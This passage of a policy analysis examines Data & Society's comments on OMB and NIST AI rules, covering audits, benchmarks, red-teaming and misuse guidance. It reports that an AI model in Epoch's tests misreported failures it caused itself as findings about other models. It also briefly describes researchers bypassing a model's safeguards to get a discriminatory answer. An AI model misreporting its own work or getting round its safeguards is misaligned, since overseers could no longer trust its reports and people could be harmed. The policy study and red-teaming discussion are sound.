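| Impact assessments | Agencies must complete one before use and reject the AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks | Agencies must complete one before use, with a cost analysis, an internal reviewer and a signature accepting the risk |
| Consultation | Agencies must consult affected groups but may proceed despite negative feedback | Agencies must let users and the public submit feedback, "where appropriate" |
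| Discrimination | Agencies must control disparities that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias | Agencies must plan for unlawful discrimination and monitor for possible violations of civil rights law |
| Waivers | Chief AI officers may waive any practice but must tell OMB and publish a summary | Almost the same |
| Grants | OMB encourages agencies to consider the practices when choosing grant criteria | No provision |

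M-25-21 weakened the rules on consultation the most. An agency could probably satisfy them with a feedback form, whereas Data & Society had wanted affected groups to help decide whether the agency needed the system at all. The new memorandum also drops the special attention to underserved communities, so agencies may now more easily approve a tool that works badly for a group without breaking the law.

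Data & Society got the public summaries of waivers it wanted, but not its list of practices that no one could waive. In 2024, OMB refused to ban any uses of AI, saying that agencies had to manage the risks anyway. It also declined to make agencies publish more of their AI documentation, so the inventory did not become the public collection of assessments that Oduro and her co-authors had wanted.

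The RegLab signers had more success on scope. Both memoranda apply the practices when AI is "a principal basis" for a decision, which is close to the wording the signers had proposed. M-25-21 also exempts small, temporary pilots if the chief AI officer certifies them.

Federal policy still reflects some of the July demands after the change of president. M-25-21 still covers law enforcement, although both memoranda exclude national security systems and intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices. PATTERN should now count as AI, because M-25-21 does not exclude any system for being too simple and lists predicting reoffending among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. OMB also partly addressed the concern about energy. In 2024 it encouraged agencies to consider the environmental impact of computing-heavy services, and M-25-21 still favors models that need less computing power.

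This continuity is partly due to laws Congress passed in 2020 and 2022, which required OMB to issue guidance and agencies to publish inventories. The Federation of American Scientists describes M-25-21 as similar to its predecessor but more flexible and agency-driven. That seems right, and it means people's protection depends heavily on how each agency reads the rules.

### Compliance in late 2026

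M-25-21 is still in force. It gave agencies a year to put the minimum practices in place, so the deadline passed in April 2026. There appears to be no public, government-wide count of how many high-impact systems comply, and the evidence from individual agencies is mixed.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Under M-25-21, AI used in federal hiring is presumed high-impact only when it is a principal basis for the decision. An agency can argue that a tool merely helps a human evaluator, even if the evaluator nearly always follows the tool's recommendation.

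Human oversight also costs money. An Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, according to an October report by Will (2026), *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. M-25-21 requires human oversight suited to each high-impact use, but the requirement comes with no funding for the staff.

A Department of Homeland Security directive prohibits improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of people's emotional state, which is close to the bans that Oduro and her co-authors proposed. But the version that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that a prohibition with an "off switch"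 doesn't count as a rule.

A waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the department should still have to report to OMB when it waives a minimum practice. But the prohibitions are the department's own, and Bowman objected that the officer could waive them without setting an expiration date or notifying Congress or the public.

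## The 2024 comments to NIST on AI safety standards

On 21 December 2023, NIST (2023) asked the public for help with three parts of its work under Executive Order 14110:

- Guidelines on AI safety and security. These included a companion to the Risk Management Framework for generative AI, guidance on evaluating and auditing AI, and procedures for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system produce bad results in order to find its flaws.
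- Ways to label, trace and detect synthetic content, such as AI-generated images.
- A plan for working with other countries on AI standards.

NIST said it was especially interested in "specific and actionable" information and wanted to know what each practice would cost. Oduro and four colleagues submitted comments for Data & Society on 2 February 2024, the day of the deadline. They made seven recommendations in about nine pages. None dealt with labeling or detecting synthetic content, and they gave no costs.

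### The seven recommendations

Three of the recommendations concern participation and expertise. The co-authors asked NIST to keep the framework's sociotechnical focus, to define the harms of generative AI broadly, and to involve many professions, including prompt engineers, ethnographers, and labor advocates. They also wanted to involve the public, since anyone who can type a sentence can look for flaws in a chatbot, whereas finding bugs in older software took technical skill. NIST could help organizations collect public reports of flaws, and developers could test later models on the prompts that exposed them.

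Participation matters more here because general-purpose models are hard to assess in the usual way. An assessor studying a state's home-care tool knows what the tool decides and can interview the applicants. But a developer might release a language model that different customers build into a tutoring app, a legal help line, and software that summarizes patients' notes. The developer could not have listed these uses in advance, and therefore could not have listed the people affected. A wrong date may be trivial in the tutoring app, but on the help line it could cause a tenant to lose her home.

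As a remedy, Data & Society proposed combining expert and community panels, workshops, surveys and continued evaluation after release. This has the same problem, because a developer who doesn't know who will use the model can't assemble a representative panel of users. Dividing the work would be easier. The developer could test the model for general weaknesses, and each company that builds on it could assess its own product with the people affected. NIST had asked what developers, deployers and end users should each do, but the co-authors did not propose a division of work.

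The co-authors recommended using existing documentation and assessment methods. Model cards describe how a developer built a model, what it is for and when not to use it. Datasheets do the same for datasets, and risk cards record examples of harmful prompts and outputs. The co-authors also recommended human rights and algorithmic impact assessments. They wrote that such practices don't need an overhaul to be useful for generative AI, although they had called for a "methodological shift" a few pages earlier. These claims can both be true, because a model card can accompany the model from customer to customer, but an impact assessment still has to examine a particular use.

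Two more recommendations cover audits, benchmarks and red-teaming. The last recommendation, on international standards, contains perhaps the filing's most practical request. Generative models perform worse in languages with little online text, so Oduro and her co-authors wanted NIST to focus on whether multilingual models work equally well in every language they support. For example, a developer could ask a model the same questions in English and Yoruba and publish both scores.

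### Who may audit whom

According to Data & Society, the biggest problems in auditing are often not technical. An independent auditor may need a developer to provide data and access to a model, but contracts and regulations rarely require this. NIST cannot order access. The co-authors suggested that it "template the relationships" between auditors, vendors and customers, which could mean drafting standard contract terms.

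The comments' evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.70. Under a long-standing federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

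The filing cites *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues including Metcalf and Vecchione. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. After checking the students' findings and contacting employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

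The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, because it applies only when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the rest are violating the law.

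The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.80, yet auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market do worse. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer with a bad result may prefer risking a city fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day to publishing evidence for a federal discrimination case.

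The study supports the filing's claim that relationships can ruin an audit regime, but it is weak evidence about auditors' access. Wright and colleagues mention access only in a footnote, and their main finding is that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) addresses access more directly, noting that the city's rules leave it to auditors to decide how to examine the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

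Local Law 144 also can't show that technical problems are secondary in general. Its audits require simple arithmetic, but there is no equally simple way to measure whether a chatbot treats people fairly across thousands of open-ended conversations. Oduro and her co-authors suspected that, with practice, auditors would overcome the current limits on explaining AI systems, but the New York audits don't test this.

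Later findings also point to weak enforcement. *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that the city relied on complaints and had received none by September 2024. A crowd-sourced tracker had found only 25 companies with posted audits, and two had since taken theirs down.

A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller suggests one reason for the lack of complaints. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Standard contract terms would not have fixed the city's handling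 of complaints or its review of audits. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

### Benchmarks and real work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to score and compare AI systems. Data & Society accepted that benchmarks can rank systems but warned NIST that they reveal little about whether a system suits the job it is given. If a regulator allows products onto the market based on a score, developers have a reason to pursue the score at the expense of usefulness. The co-authors also objected to the contents of some test datasets, including mugshots of minors in one of NIST's own face recognition tests.

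The research group Epoch AI has since compared benchmark scores with performance at work. It gave AI models tasks its own employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard in November 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

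Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leaders in an October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. The average also doesn't show a serious mistake by GPT-6 Astra. In an experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

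Epoch's reviews of other organizations' benchmarks also give the co-authors some support. In October 2026, Epoch verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to assess four others, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Still, this is a case for better benchmarks, since Epoch's work test is itself a benchmark, with set tasks and a scoring guide. It is closer to the job and takes more effort to grade. It can also register real progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and now partly automates that step. But the test measures whether a model's work satisfies one employer. It would not reveal whether the model treats job applicants or patients unfairly, which was closer to the co-authors' concern.

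### When red-teaming works

NIST had asked what red-teaming can and can't find. Data & Society replied that it works best when the flaws are well defined, when outside groups have access to the system, and when it is part of a broader assessment. The developer also needs the resources to fix what the red team finds, and if the system is already in use, people harmed by it need a way to get redress. These conditions come from a 2023 policy brief that Metcalf and Singh wrote with three others.

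Suppose a hospital wants to test a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Asking the red team to make the chatbot recommend more than the maximum dose gives them a clearer goal than asking them to find anything bad, and it produces failures that engineers can fix and test again. Outsiders need access because the vendor might otherwise hide an embarrassing failure. Fixing the chatbot does not help a patient who has already taken the wrong dose.

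If flaws are defined in advance, the team may not look for others. The filing's proposal to collect reports from the public could help, because users would come across unexpected problems that red teams could then test for systematically.

In September 2024, CDT and Data & Society gave NIST's AI Safety Institute more detailed advice. They recommended that red teams include specialists in each harm and people who understand its social side. A team made up only of experts in complex hacking, for instance, might neglect phishing emails. They also said developers should teach red-teamers about known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and test the model with the filters and tools that customers will have.

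### Should a guide to misuse cover bias?

That advice was part of a joint comment on the institute's July 2024 draft guide, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). Dual-use foundation models are broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. The comment names no signatories. It lists Miranda Bogen of CDT and Brian Chen of Data & Society as contacts and mentions Oduro only as a co-author of a brief it cites, so its positions are those of the two organizations.

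The draft covered deliberate misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, deception, child sexual abuse material, and non-consensual intimate images. It explicitly excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up). CDT and Data & Society gave two reasons to include them.

First, some people misuse models to discriminate. Researchers bypassed a model's safeguards by manipulating how it selected words, and got it to respond to a request for a video game that rewards violence against minorities.

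Second, the harms the draft already covers affect some groups more than others. Abusers who make or share intimate images without consent disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people, often as part of wider abuse by a partner. A developer who ignores this may design a poor safeguard. Automated filters already remove a disproportionate share of images of LGBTQ+ people from training data. If a tool for detecting fake intimate images had a similar weakness, it would give less protection to LGBTQ+ people, who are especially likely to need it.

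The comment also says that an estimated 96% of deepfake videos online are non-consensual intimate depictions. The figure comes from a 2019 report by the company Deeptrace, published before generative AI was widely available. It doesn't show who the victims were, so it adds little to the argument about bias.

There is a good case for limiting the guide to misuse. Misuse involves someone trying to do harm, and developers can respond by restricting access, monitoring accounts and blocking jailbreaks. These measures don't help when an honest employer uses a biased hiring tool as the vendor intended. CDT and Data & Society concede that different risks need different experts, tests and remedies. NIST was covering bias in the generative AI companion to the Risk Management Framework, which it also published in July.

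Even a narrow guide could cover discrimination when it is the purpose of the misuse, and could recommend that developers check that their safeguards work for the people most often targeted. The two organizations make a strong case for both in their joint comment. Their case on hallucination is weaker because hallucination is usually accidental, though they are right that someone could deliberately spread a model's convincing falsehoods.

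The comment also says developers should be able to release a model with some unmanaged risks if the benefits clearly outweigh them, and that this matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It recommends that developers document how they weighed the risks against the benefits, and that they warn customers that fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) can undo a model's safeguards, even when the new training data looks harmless.

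### Oduro's charge against the generative AI profile

Oduro made the argument about bias under her own name in *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short* (16 September 2024), where she wrote that bias and discrimination "do not belong in a separate bucket". She used several of the joint comment's examples, including intimate images and Russia's use of social media during the 2016 election, but this doesn't show that she helped write the comment.

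Her article also criticizes NIST's Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile, the companion document that the February filing had tried to influence. The profile lists 12 risks, including "harmful bias and homogenization", and suggests actions for managing them. Oduro approved of some actions, such as monitoring how a system affects different parts of the population. But she objected that the actions on bias, including those on multidisciplinary expertise, participation and testing for discrimination, were less specific than in the draft NIST published for comment. She accepted that the long draft needed cutting but saw "no excuse" for these cuts.

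NIST shortened the profile from more than 400 suggested actions in the April draft to just over 200 in July. This makes her charge plausible, but it doesn't show that NIST cut more on bias than on other subjects. In the final text, NIST still tells organizations to compare a system's performance across demographic groups, to use field tests with people from those groups, and to build interdisciplinary teams. Oduro's complaint is therefore about detail, which matters in a voluntary guide because a company that wants to do little can satisfy a general instruction more easily than a specific one.

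The final profile also overlaps with parts of the February filing. According to an appendix, tests before release may not reflect the conditions in which people use a system. The appendix also describes focus groups, field testing and red-teaming by members of the public. NIST had already listed field testing and red-teaming in its request, so the overlap is weak evidence that the filing changed anything.

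### From AI safety to standards and innovation

The AI Safety Institute issued a second draft of its misuse guide in January 2025, shortly before Trump took office. The draft included more about open-weight models and about companies that build on someone else's model, two of the joint comment's concerns. The institute also told developers to consider marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do. But the draft still focused on deliberate misuse.

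Oduro had hoped that the institute would write detailed standards on bias, but the new administration changed the institute's priorities. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent a new agreement to members of the institute's consortium, which Data & Society had joined. The agreement replaced references to AI safety and AI fairness with a request to work on reducing "ideological bias."

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it industry's main contact in the government for testing AI systems and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also evaluate foreign AI systems for security weaknesses. Separately, the Take It Down Act, enacted in May, had made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

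In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its Risk Management Framework. NIST could do so and still keep the sentence about AI being "inherently sociotechnical", which mentions none of these subjects. The framework also advises having a team with diverse demographics, disciplines and experience inform decisions about risk. That advice is more vulnerable to removal, and the February filing had asked NIST to build on advice of that kind.
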